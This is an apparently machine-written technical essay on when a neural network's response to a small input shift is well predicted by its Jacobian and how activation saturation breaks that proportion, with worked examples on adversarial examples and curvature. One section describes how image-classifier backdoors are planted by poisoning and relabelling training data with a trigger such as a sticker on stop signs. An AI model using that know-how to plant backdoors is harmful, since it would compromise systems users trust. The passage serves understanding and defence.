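# When a neural network responds in proportion to a small input shift, and when saturation breaks the proportion

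## The assumption and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. In an image classifier, the input list holds the brightness of every pixel in each colour channel, and the output list holds one score per class. Training sets the function's internal numbers, called weights and biases, and produces a fixed function f. Evaluating f at an input x is easier than working out how f will react when x changes, since there may be billions of weights and biases. Researchers therefore often replace the network near x with its first-order Taylor expansion, a much simpler function whose output changes in proportion to the change in the input. The replacement is accurate for small enough changes, and the main difficulty is finding out how small they must be.

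Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, write the standard layered network as a recursion. Layer i takes the outputs aᵢ₋₁ of the layer before it and computes

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), starting from a₀ = x.

The sum inside the brackets is the pre-activation, and φ is the activation function, which acts on each unit separately. After the last hidden layer, one more weighted sum gives the logits, which are the raw scores for the classes, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities. A weighted sum changes in exact proportion to a shift in its inputs, so any failure of proportion in this kind of network comes from φ or the softmax. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, add attention and normalisation layers, which can also break the proportion.

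### Shift, response and remainder

Add a change δ to the input. This is the input shift, and the response is the change it causes in the output, f(x + δ) − f(x). The Jacobian J(x) is a matrix of slopes at x: the entry in row i and column j is the partial derivative of output i with respect to input j. Multiplying it by the shift gives the linear prediction, J(x)δ, and the expansion is

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ + remainder.

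This equation holds for any function with a derivative at x, because the remainder is defined as whatever the linear prediction leaves over. The assumption is that the remainder is small enough to drop. As δ shrinks, the remainder shrinks faster than δ does, so its share of the response goes to zero wherever the linear prediction is not zero. For a shift of a given length, the size of the remainder depends on how quickly the Jacobian changes between x and x + δ, which the derivative at x alone does not determine.

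Without the remainder, doubling the shift doubles the response, reversing the shift reverses it, and the response to two shifts together is the sum of the responses to each. A function such as f(x) = Wx + b has these properties everywhere. Its Jacobian is W at every input, so a given shift causes the same response at every input. Linearity near x is a much weaker condition, because the network's Jacobian differs from input to input and its remainder is small only for short shifts. Such a network could follow its linear prediction closely around each of a thousand photographs and still respond differently to the same δ at each one.

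How far "near x" extends depends on the chosen tolerance. The linear regime is the range of shift sizes over which the response stays within that tolerance of the linear prediction. The departure scale is the smallest shift size at which the response differs from the prediction by more than the tolerance, in length or direction. In *How Local Is Local Enough?*, Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues (2026) measured departure scales in trained image encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector of features) and found typical values below one step of the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

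### A two-unit network by hand

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output. The hidden units use ReLU, which passes a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

At x = (2, 1) the pre-activations are 5 and 1, so both units are on and the output is 5 + 3 = 8. While both stay on, the ReLUs have no effect and the output is 5x₁ − 2x₂, so the Jacobian is the single row (5, −2).

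Shifting the second input up by 0.5 makes the pre-activations 5.5 and 0.5 and the output 5.5 + 1.5 = 7. The response is −1, which equals the linear prediction of −2 × 0.5, so the remainder is exactly zero.

If the second input shifts by 2 instead, the pre-activations become 7 and −1, the second unit switches off, and the output is again 7. The shift is four times as large, but the response is still −1, while the linear prediction is −4. With a shift of 4, the output rises to 9, a response of +1 against a prediction of −8, so even the predicted sign is wrong. The direction of the shift also matters, since any increase in the first input keeps both units on and the linear prediction stays exact.

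ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so linearization is exact within each piece. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) states that linearization is also exact for leaky ReLU, a variant with a small slope below zero, until a shift moves some unit from one branch to the other.

A linear prediction can also fail because a unit switches on. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives a toy loan model that computes two ReLU outputs, an approval score and a premium, from age and income. In one example, an applicant's age goes from 20 to 30 and their income from $30,000 to $50,000. The path crosses three linear pieces, with breaks a third and two thirds of the way along. At the start, the score unit is off, with a pre-activation of −1, so its row of the Jacobian is all zeros. The linear prediction is therefore no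 change in the score, but the score rises from 0 to 2. The premium falls by 4, to zero, while the linear prediction is a fall of 6.

### Activation functions

Five functions account for most of what follows. In each line z is a pre-activation or, for softmax, a logit.

- ReLU, max(0, z), is flat for negative z and has slope 1 for positive z.
- GELU, z times the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, is a smooth relative of ReLU and flattens only on the far negative side.
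- The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), climbs from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends.
- The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, has the same S shape between −1 and 1 and also flattens at both ends.
- Softmax divides e raised to each logit by the sum of those terms over all classes, and flattens once one logit is far ahead of the rest.

A unit is in saturation when it is on the flat part of its activation function, where further shifts barely change its output. Softmax can also flatten a response. With two classes, increasing the lead in the logits from 5 to 10 raises the leading class's probability only from 0.9933 to 0.99995. Since the logits may respond in proportion while the probability hardly moves, a claim of proportionality should specify which output it concerns. Analysts usually state the assumption for logits.

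### Goodfellow's linearity hypothesis

The idea that trained networks are close to linear spread largely because of a puzzle about image classifiers. Szegedy and colleagues had found that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image, invisible to a person, make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed that networks are vulnerable to these altered images, called adversarial examples, because they behave too linearly. Earlier explanations had blamed extreme nonlinearity.

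Their argument starts from a single weighted sum. With weight vector w,

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ.

Suppose no entry of δ may exceed ε in size. The most damaging choice moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, so that every term in w·δ is positive. If there are n inputs and the average size of a weight is m, the weighted sum grows by εmn. For fixed ε and m, this increase is proportional to the number of inputs.

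A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If every weight has size 0.01 and each input moves by one brightness step, 1/255 of the range, in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by about 5.9. If the signs of the changes were random, most of the terms would cancel and the sum would typically move by about 0.015. This is why a chosen shift can do damage where noise of the same size does almost nothing. The argument holds m fixed as n grows. If weights shrink like 1/√n, as they do under common ways of initialising a network, the effect grows like √n, more slowly but still without limit.

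Extending the argument from one weighted sum to a deep network requires assuming that the network is also close to linear. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are designed this way. ReLU units, and maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums, are intentionally close to linear because that makes them easy to train. Practitioners tune sigmoid networks to stay out of saturation for the same reason. If the assumption holds, an attack derived from a linear model should work on a real network. Their fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They also plotted the ten logits for one digit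 as ε varied, and the curves were visibly piecewise linear.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A one-step attack needs only a direction in which the cost rises far enough, so it can succeed even when the linear prediction is badly wrong about the size of the response. The plot had to be piecewise linear because a maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so the informative feature is the length of the pieces.

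Sotoudeh and Thakur tested whether networks are linear between test images and their fast-gradient adversarial examples. They used an algorithm that finds every linear piece along a line through a network's input space. If the network were linear over that distance, the line would stay on one piece, but it crossed many, and more than a random shift of the same size did. Since a network with many pieces can still be nearly linear if their slopes are similar, they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients further along the line. The average discrepancy was above 250%. The tangent at an image therefore does not describe the network all the way out to the adversarial example. This result does not affect the dimension argument for a single weighted sum.

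Dimension seems to matter in practice. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same images to several resolutions and found that the distortion needed for an attack falls as resolution rises. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. Two other explanations of adversarial examples do not require the response to be proportional. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, see no consensus on the mechanism and favour superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, find that the images a standard classifier confidently assigns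 to one class spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, which puts almost any image close to every class.

### Who relies on the expansion now

The first-order expansion is also used outside work on the hypothesis. Attribution methods, which credit an output to individual pixels, use derivatives to measure each pixel's influence. ODIN, which detects out-of-distribution images (images unlike the training data), moves each image one step along the sign of a gradient before scoring it. Szymkowiak and colleagues trace this step to a first-order expansion of the log-probability. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) applies the expansion to random noise in a language model's input embedding, the vectors that represent the words, as part of a method for detecting false statements. *DSP-Reg* (2026) uses it to model what happens when a classifier is given a new kind of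 data. Its derivation assumes infinitesimal shifts, but a change from photographs to sketches, for example, is much larger than that.

Few of these uses come with a check of the assumption. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) checks it for single transformer layers and reports an error of around 5% for shifts with a scale factor below 0.1.

In work on robustness, the assumption can enter as a modelling choice. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a game in which an attacker and a defender each add a shift of length at most ε, and they score it using a linear approximation of the classifier within 2ε of the input x. They justify this for ReLU networks by arguing that the approximation causes problems only near the places where flat pieces of the decision boundary meet, and that these places have no volume. But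 the region within 2ε of them does have volume, and finding out how many inputs fall inside it requires measurement.

### Backdoors, and the trigger as a shift

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a model and that appears only when the input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger. To plant one in an image classifier, the attacker typically adds the trigger to some of the training images, relabels those images as the target, which is the class the attacker wants, and trains as usual. Gu and colleagues built a classifier for US street signs that labels a stop sign as a speed limit when a particular sticker is on it. Accuracy on clean signs fell by less than 1%, so an ordinary test would not expose the backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US intelligence research programme, also describes such backdoors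 as dormant in normal testing.

The general definition of a backdoor, as in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026), allows any function that inserts a trigger into an input. Analysts often restrict this function to addition. Erichson, Taylor and Mahoney (2020), in *Noise-Response Analysis of Deep Neural Networks Quantifies Robustness and Fingerprints Structural Malware*, define a backdoor by a fixed pattern that, when added to an input x, makes the network assign x to the target class, whatever its class was before. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, write the trigger as αv, where v is a unit vector and α is the strength. The trigger is then an input shift that can be increased from zero, and the linear prediction for the change in the logits is αJ(x)v. If that prediction stayed accurate up to full strength, the attack would succeed on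 x exactly when the target's logit plus its predicted change exceeded the same sum for every other class.

The narrower assumption excludes some triggers. A sticker covers the pixels beneath it, so the shift it causes depends on the image and is not one fixed vector. Some triggers for language models are abstract concepts or features of the conversation, with no obvious vector. A trigger that covers few pixels can still cause a large shift. A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels on a black corner changes 27 inputs by the full brightness range, a shift of length √27, or about 5.2, whereas changing every input of a 32 by 32 colour image by one brightness step gives a length of about 0.22. A network could also detect its trigger with a unit that is off on every clean image, like the score unit in the loan example. The Jacobian at a clean image would then include no contribution from that unit, even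 if the expansion were accurate for small shifts.

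## What limits the error of the linear prediction

The remainder comes from changes in the Jacobian between x and x + δ. Szymkowiak and colleagues write the response as a sum of the network's local slopes along the straight path from one to the other:

f(x + δ) − f(x) = ∫₀¹ J(x + tδ)δ dt.

If the Jacobian kept its starting value all the way, the integral would equal the linear prediction J(x)δ. Subtracting that prediction leaves

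remainder = ∫₀¹ [J(x + tδ) − J(x)]δ dt.

The remainder is therefore at most ‖δ‖ times the largest change in the Jacobian along the path. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) uses an inequality of this form for a single output. The inequality holds for both smooth networks, where the Jacobian changes gradually, and ReLU networks, where it changes in jumps.

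### Smooth networks

Take a single output, such as one logit, so that the Jacobian is one row, the gradient g. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its norm is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change per unit of distance. Suppose this norm is at most H everywhere on the path. A fraction t of the way along, the gradient has changed by at most Ht‖δ‖, so

|remainder| ≤ ∫₀¹ Ht‖δ‖² dt = H‖δ‖²/2.

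Halving the shift halves the linear prediction but cuts the bound on the error to a quarter.

To turn this into a range of shift sizes, divide by the size of the linear prediction, which is c‖g‖‖δ‖, where c is the absolute cosine of the angle between the shift and the gradient. The relative error is then at most H‖δ‖/(2c‖g‖), and it stays within a tolerance τ whenever

‖δ‖ ≤ 2τc‖g‖/H.

This guaranteed range shrinks in proportion to the gradient. The function f(x) = x + 5x² has a constant second derivative of 10. At x = 0 its slope is 1, and a tolerance of 10% allows a shift of up to 0.02. At x = −0.09 the slope is 0.1, and the allowed shift falls to 0.002. At x = −0.1 the slope is zero, so the linear prediction is zero for every shift, and no shift, however small, meets the tolerance. A given shift produces the same absolute error at all three points. Saturated units are one common cause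 of small gradients.

The bound can be very loose for a random direction. With 150,528 inputs, c is typically around 0.0026, which makes the guaranteed range tiny. But H is set by the most curved direction, and the curvature along a random direction is usually far lower. Replacing H with the largest second derivative along the shift's direction gives a valid bound that is often much tighter.

An attacker who shifts an input along the gradient of a classifier's loss tends to meet both a steep slope and high curvature, and the curvature adds to the error of the linear prediction. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) compared the gradient with the direction in which the loss curves most, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The absolute cosine between the two averaged 0.43, compared with about 0.02 for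 two random directions.

Since the range depends on the ratio of H to ‖g‖, the Hessian norm alone is a poor measure of linearity. Multiplying a network's output by ten multiplies its Hessian by ten but leaves the relative error of every linear prediction unchanged. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) raises this problem for networks trained to resist adversarial examples. Their small gradients are enough to make their Hessians small, so a small Hessian does not show that they are more linear. The paper proposes normalised curvature, which is the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm (plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero). If this ratio is C and changes little along the path, the linear prediction for a shift along the gradient stays within the tolerance τ up to a length of about 2τ/C.

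In a chain of one-dimensional layers, each layer adds to the network's total normalised curvature its own normalised curvature multiplied by the slopes of all the layers before it. Steep early layers amplify the effect of curvature in later layers, because they turn a small input shift into a larger one at those layers.

### ReLU networks and activation regions

The Hessian bound does not work for ReLU. Softplus, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as β grows, and Srinivas and colleagues show that its normalised curvature can come arbitrarily close to β. In the limit, the curvature is infinite at zero and vanishes everywhere else. The Hessian of every logit in a ReLU network is therefore zero at a typical input, so it cannot be used to tell where the linear prediction will fail.

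The linear prediction at an input x has error only if the shift takes the input out of x's activation region, the set of inputs for which every hidden unit has the same on or off state as at x. The network is linear within this region. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) describes how to construct it. Each first-layer unit divides the input space with a flat boundary, and x lies on one side. Among inputs that share x's first-layer states, the second layer's pre-activations are also linear in the input, so its units add further flat boundaries, and so on through the layers. The result is a convex region with flat faces.

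Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, give the distance from x to the nearest boundary:

distance = min over hidden units of |pre-activation| / ‖gradient of pre-activation‖.

For the two-unit network worked out above, the pre-activations at (2, 1) are 5 and 1, and their gradients, (2, 1) and (1, −1), have lengths √5 and √2. Dividing each pre-activation by the length of its gradient gives distances to the two boundaries of about 2.24 and 0.71, so any shift shorter than about 0.71 has zero remainder in any direction. A longer shift can also have zero remainder if it points away from the nearer boundary.

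The linear prediction can remain accurate after the input crosses a boundary. If a path of length 1 passes through regions with slopes s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and spends a length ℓₖ in region k, the response is the sum of the sₖℓₖ. The linear prediction is s₀, so its error is the sum of the (sₖ − s₀)ℓₖ. The number of boundaries alone does not determine this error. Suppose the slope starts at 1 and the path crosses 1,000 evenly spaced boundaries, each of which changes the slope by 0.001. If the changes alternate in sign, the error is below 0.1%. If they all increase the slope, it rises to 2 and the response exceeds the prediction by half. A single boundary halfway along the path, where the slope drops from 1 to 0, produces an error of the same size.

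Bartlett and colleagues prove that cancellation on this scale happens in wide ReLU networks with random weights. The gradient jumps when the input crosses a boundary, but each unit contributes little to the gradient. With a fixed number of layers, the gradient's total change within a large ball around x becomes negligible compared with the gradient itself as the layers grow wider. The proof requires the narrowest layer's width to exceed a power of the logarithm of the widest layer's width, with an exponent of 240 times the number of hidden layers, so the result applies only to extremely wide networks. They leave open whether networks stay this close to linear after training.

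Zhang and Wu trained small networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They moved a distance of up to 0.2 from each of 1,000 test images in 100 random directions and recorded the activation regions they encountered. In each region, they compared the gradient of the difference between the two largest logits with the gradient at the image. The gradients pointed in very similar directions, so the linear regime could extend over many regions.

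Their test used a cosine, which ignores changes in length. They also moved only in directions where the linear prediction for every logit was zero, whereas an attack or a trigger would move in other directions. Sotoudeh and Thakur had tested the path to an adversarial example and found large changes in the gradient there. Zhang and Wu also cite earlier work in which the similarity between gradients falls quickly as networks get deeper.

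### What region counts imply

A network with N ReLU units has at most 2ᴺ activation patterns, since each unit is either on or off. Special constructions come close to exponential growth. For example, a network of 3n + 4 units can compute a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth. If trained networks were like this, straight paths would cross a vast number of boundaries between patterns.

Hanin and Rolnick proved that in randomly initialised networks, the average number of linear regions along a line segment is proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, N, whatever the depth. Intuitively, a unit's pre-activation rarely oscillates much along a line, so it crosses zero only a few times. In their experiments on MNIST, the number of regions along a line stayed within a small factor of N throughout training, and the average distance to the nearest region boundary stayed between about 0.4/N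 and 1.5/N.

These results give little support for a long linear regime. If the same rule held for a network with a million units, the nearest boundary would typically be about 0.000001 away, while one brightness step in a single pixel is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. Exact linearity would then end at shifts far smaller than any of practical interest. The response could stay approximately linear over larger shifts only if neighbouring regions had similar slopes, which a count of regions does not measure.

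*Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) bounds the average number of patterns over the whole input space at initialisation by N raised to the number of inputs, where N is the number of units. The bound does not depend on depth, but it is only restrictive when there are few inputs. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) states that when there are no more units than inputs, the bound is of order 2ᴺ, which is no better than the trivial bound. This is the case for an MNIST network with 192 hidden units and 784 inputs.

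The distance to the nearest boundary also doesn't measure how far the region extends in other directions. A network's predicted class can change along a path inside one region, even though its response there is exactly linear. Zhang and Wu searched the region around each test image and found points that the network assigned to other classes. These points are counterexamples to Hanin and Rolnick's suggestion that two inputs in the same region are unlikely to receive different labels. In Zhang and Wu's plain networks, one region contained an average of 1.1 of the ten classes when they trained with the larger of two learning rates, and 8.8 with the smaller. Some of the points were far from the image, at an average distance of more than 20 in an input space that measures 56 from corner to corner.

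### Why a Lipschitz bound is not enough

Work on robustness often controls a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

at every x and for every δ. This limits the size of the response but not its shape. The function |x| has L = 1. At x = 0.01 its slope is 1, so the linear prediction for a shift of −0.03 is −0.03. The actual response is +0.01, because the output goes from 0.01 to 0.02. The response respects the Lipschitz bound and has the wrong sign.

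No linear function fits the response of |x| to shifts around x = 0, however small the shifts are. Shifts of +0.001 and −0.001 both raise the output by 0.001, whereas a linear response would change sign with the shift. The same happens with shifts of a millionth. A neural network can compute this function exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

A Lipschitz constant L gives only a weak bound on the remainder. Wherever the gradient exists, the response and the linear prediction are each at most L‖δ‖ in size, so the remainder is at most 2L‖δ‖. This bound shrinks only in proportion to the shift, so it does not guarantee that the relative error improves for smaller shifts. A Lipschitz bound on the gradient, which H provides, makes it improve. The Hessian bound is tighter for shifts shorter than 4L/H, and the Lipschitz bound is tighter for longer ones.

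As a network gets deeper, the bound on its curvature, or how fast its derivative changes, can grow even when its Lipschitz constant stays bounded. In *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), a network whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but its curvature bound is the sum of the layers' bounds. With fifty layers that each contribute 0.5, the response to a unit shift is still at most 1, while the curvature bound is 25. Conversely, f(x) = 1000x has a Lipschitz constant of 1000 but is linear, so its curvature is zero.

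### The local linearity measure and curvature regularisation

Global bounds like these must hold at every input, so they are usually loose at any particular one. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the error near each input instead. For a loss function ℓ and shifts that move no pixel by more than ε, their local linearity measure is the largest first-order residual:

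γ(ε, x) = max over allowed δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δ·∇ℓ(x)|.

The change in the loss is the linear prediction plus the residual, so for every allowed shift

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x)| ≤ |δ·∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x).

If both terms on the right are small, no allowed shift can raise the loss by much. In practice the maximum has to be found by search, and Qin and colleagues used 50 gradient-based steps. If the search misses the worst shift, the estimate of γ is too low and the inequality is no longer guaranteed.

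"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" uses the measure γ to study adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples generated by an attack during training. On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to 8 brightness steps per pixel, γ was around 10 when the attack took only one or two gradient steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more. Training against a weak attack can make the loss curve so sharply that the gradient at x misleads the attack, while a stronger attack still succeeds. The paper proposes adding γ and the size of the linear prediction to the training objective, which penalizes this curvature. Networks trained this way lost less accuracy when the attack became stronger, and training on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, was five times faster than adversarial training.

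Curvature regularisation is a related method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalise

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where z is a unit vector along the sign of the gradient and h is a fixed step. The finite step matters, because the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero and would hide changes between regions. On CIFAR-10, the method raised one network's accuracy under a strong attack from 0.0% to 36.3%, against 43.7% for adversarial training. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 94.9% to 81.2%.

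In a linear model, the damage from an input shift depends on the slope of the loss, and upward curvature adds to it. Curvature can therefore make a network more vulnerable even if, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, too much linearity causes adversarial examples. Suppose the loss must rise by 1 to change the label and the slope is 1. With no curvature, the shortest successful shift has length 1. With a second derivative of 4 along the same direction, a shift of 0.5 is enough, since 0.5 + 4 × 0.5²/2 = 1.

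The residual γ is an absolute error in the loss, so a smaller γ does not by itself mean a longer linear regime. If γ and the linear prediction both fall tenfold, the relative error is unchanged. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robust training reduced a similar error by about two orders of magnitude on 10,000 ImageNet images. That measure squares the deviation, so the typical deviation fell by roughly a factor of ten. Like γ, it is not divided by the slope. Szymkowiak and colleagues, who use a relative tolerance, found that adversarial training made the linear prediction smaller without extending the range over which it holds.

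### The radius of convergence

For smooth functions, adding higher-order terms can correct an inaccurate first-order expansion only up to a certain distance. A Taylor series converges within a radius equal to the distance from its centre to the nearest real or complex singularity, a point where the function stops being well behaved.

The sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is smooth for every real z. But its denominator is zero when e⁻ᶻ = −1, which happens at z = ±iπ and at odd multiples of these values. Its series around zero,

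1/2 + z/4 − z³/48 + z⁵/480 − …,

therefore converges only for |z| < π. The table compares the series with the true value on either side of the limit.

| Highest power kept | z = 2 | z = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.500 |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 2.300 |
| 7 | 0.873 | −1.154 |
| True value | 0.881 | 0.982 |

At z = 2 the extra terms help. At z = 4 they make the approximation worse and worse.

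A linear prediction can fail well inside the Taylor series' radius of convergence and can stay accurate far outside it. Around z = 0, the sigmoid's radius is π, but its response stays within 10% of the linear prediction only up to a shift of about 1.2. Around z = 10, the radius is √(10² + π²), or about 10.5, but the error exceeds 10% after a shift of about 0.2. The function log(1 + eᶻ) has the same radius at z = 20 as the sigmoid, about 20.2, yet its linear prediction for a shift of +100 is almost exact. The radius is no use for ReLU, because the series around z = 1 is z, which converges everywhere but is wrong for every negative z.

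Sao (2026), in *Ghosts of Softmax*, derives a radius for changes to a network's weights during training. Suppose the weights move a distance s in a fixed direction and each logit zₖ changes linearly, to zₖ + aₖs. The cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers, then contains the logarithm of

F(s) = Σₖ exp(zₖ + aₖs).

F is positive for every real s but can be zero at some complex values of s, and its logarithm has a singularity at each zero. Let Δ be the spread of the logit slopes, the largest aₖ minus the smallest. If the imaginary part of s is smaller than π/Δ in absolute value, the terms of F all lie in the same half of the complex plane, so they cannot sum to zero. The radius of convergence is therefore at least π/Δ. With two classes whose logits differ by m, it is exactly √(m² + π²)/Δ. In tests on six small trained networks, a single gradient step shorter than π/Δ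 never destroyed accuracy, and failures began between one and ten times that length.

The same algebra applies to input shifts if a unit direction u in input space replaces the direction in weight space and the entries of J(x)u replace the slopes aₖ. If the logits respond linearly along u with slopes ranging from −3 to 5, the series for the loss converges for shifts up to at least π/8, or about 0.39. With two classes and a logit gap of 5, the radius of convergence rises to about 0.74.

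But the derivation assumes the logits are linear, and for input shifts that is usually the assumption in doubt. The formula covers only the nonlinearity that softmax adds after the logits, so it does not apply to claims about the logits themselves. It also leaves out singularities from sigmoid or tanh units inside the network, which may be closer than those from softmax. Sao's experiments do not transfer either, because they measured whether a network kept its accuracy after its weights changed. An input shift does not change the weights and affects the output for only one input.

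## How saturation breaks proportionality

A bound on the remainder limits how wrong the linear prediction can be, but doesn't show whether the prediction is too large or too small. When saturation causes the error, its direction depends on where the unit starts and where the shift takes it. The table shows several shifts to the pre-activation of one sigmoid unit.

| Starting pre-activation | Shift | Linear prediction | Response | Response as a share of the prediction |
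|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 98% |
| 0 | +1 | 0.250 | 0.231 | 92% |
| 0 | +2 | 0.500 | 0.381 | 76% |
| 0 | +4 | 1.000 | 0.482 | 48% |
| 4 | +4 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 25% |
| 4 | −1 | −0.018 | −0.029 | 167% |
| 4 | −2 | −0.035 | −0.101 | 287% |
| 4 | −4 | −0.071 | −0.482 | 682% |

The sigmoid is steepest at a pre-activation of 0, where its slope is 0.25. From there, a shift of about 1.17 produces a response 10% smaller than the linear prediction, which is the slope times the shift. The error keeps growing with larger shifts because the response can never exceed 0.5, while the prediction has no limit. At a pre-activation of 4, the slope is only 0.018. A shift of −4 returns the unit to the steep part of the curve, so the response is about 6.8 times the prediction.

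Saturation can make the Jacobian either overestimate or underestimate a unit's response. It overestimates when a shift drives the unit into its flat part, because the prediction extends the steep initial slope past the point where the curve levels off. It also overestimates when the unit starts in its flat part and moves deeper into it, as in the table's fifth row. It underestimates when the unit starts in its flat part and the shift brings it out. The predicted sign is correct in every row because the sigmoid always increases.

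The saturated unit also has a much shorter linear regime. Starting from z = 4, the relative error passes 10% after a shift of about 0.2 in either direction. For a small shift δ, the relative error is about half the size of the shift times the normalised curvature, which for a sigmoid with output σ(z) is |1 − 2σ(z)|. This curvature is 0.96 at z = 4 but zero at z = 0, where the relative error is only about δ²/12. The saturated unit's absolute error is still below 0.0004 at a shift of 0.2, so which starting point is safer can depend on whether the tolerance is relative or absolute.

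### Other functions with flat parts

The hyperbolic tangent is a rescaled sigmoid, tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1, so it reaches the same percentage errors at half the shift. Starting from 0, the error in the linear prediction reaches 10% at a shift of about 0.58. Starting from 2, a shift of −2 changes the output by 6.8 times the predicted amount.

The earlier ReLU examples show both failures. In the two-unit network, a unit switched off and the response fell short of the prediction. In the loan model, the score unit was off before the shift, so the linear prediction for it was zero, but its output rose. The same would happen to a unit that only a backdoor's trigger switches on. Unlike a sigmoid unit, a ReLU unit that is on never saturates as its pre-activation rises.

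Softmax saturates in two places in a transformer. One is attention. Each attention head scores every earlier position in the text, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of vectors called values. A score is the dot product of two vectors, the query of the current position and the key of the earlier one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that when only one key changes, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score. The slope at weight α is α(1 − α), which is small when α is near 0 or 1.

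*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a small weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α). For α = 0.01, that is a rise of 4.6. A linear prediction has the weight increasing by 0.046, but it actually increases by 0.49, about eleven times as much.

Saturation also breaks proportionality at the classifier's output. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) shows that the gradient of a class's probability S includes the gradient of its logit multiplied by S(1 − S). Suppose that one of two classes leads by 6 in the logits and that the lead shrinks in proportion to the shift, by 1 per unit. The leading class's probability falls by 0.045 over the first three units and by 0.453 over the next three, and the total fall is 34 times the linear prediction. The losing class's log-probability rises almost linearly at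 first, at a rate of 0.998 per unit of shift, and flattens only after that class takes the lead.

Clipping can flatten the response before the image reaches the network. Pixel values have a legal range, usually 0 to 1 after scaling, and software that adds a shift often sets values outside that range to the nearest limit. A pixel at 0.9 that should rise by 0.3 then rises by only 0.1, and adding a white patch to a corner that is already white changes nothing. The network may still respond in proportion to the shift it receives. Comparing the response with J(x) times the clipped shift separates the effect of clipping from nonlinearity in the network. Szymkowiak and colleagues let their shifted images leave the legal range, so clipping cannot explain why the response of image encoders to long shifts falls below the linear prediction.

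### A partly saturated layer

In a layer whose units start at different pre-activations, the two failures can offset each other. Let unit i have pre-activation zᵢ, input weights wᵢ and output weight vᵢ. Then

response = Σᵢ vᵢ[φ(zᵢ + wᵢ·δ) − φ(zᵢ)]

linear prediction = Σᵢ vᵢφ′(zᵢ)(wᵢ·δ).

If all the predicted contributions have the same sign, the layer's ratio of response to prediction is an average of the units' ratios, weighted by each unit's predicted contribution.

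If a layer has 100 sigmoid units with output weights of 1, half at pre-activation 0 and half at −4, a shift that raises every pre-activation by 4 raises each unit's output by 0.482. That is 48% of the linear prediction for units at 0 and 682% for units at −4. The layer's summed output rises by 48.2, which is 90% of the predicted 53.5. Someone who measured only the summed output might conclude that the layer is nearly linear, although every unit is far from its own linear prediction.

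A layer can respond in the opposite direction from its linear prediction even though none of its units does. If the units at −4 have output weights of −1 instead, the two halves cancel and the response is zero, while the linear prediction is 46.5. With output weights of −2, the response is −24.1 and the prediction is 42.9.

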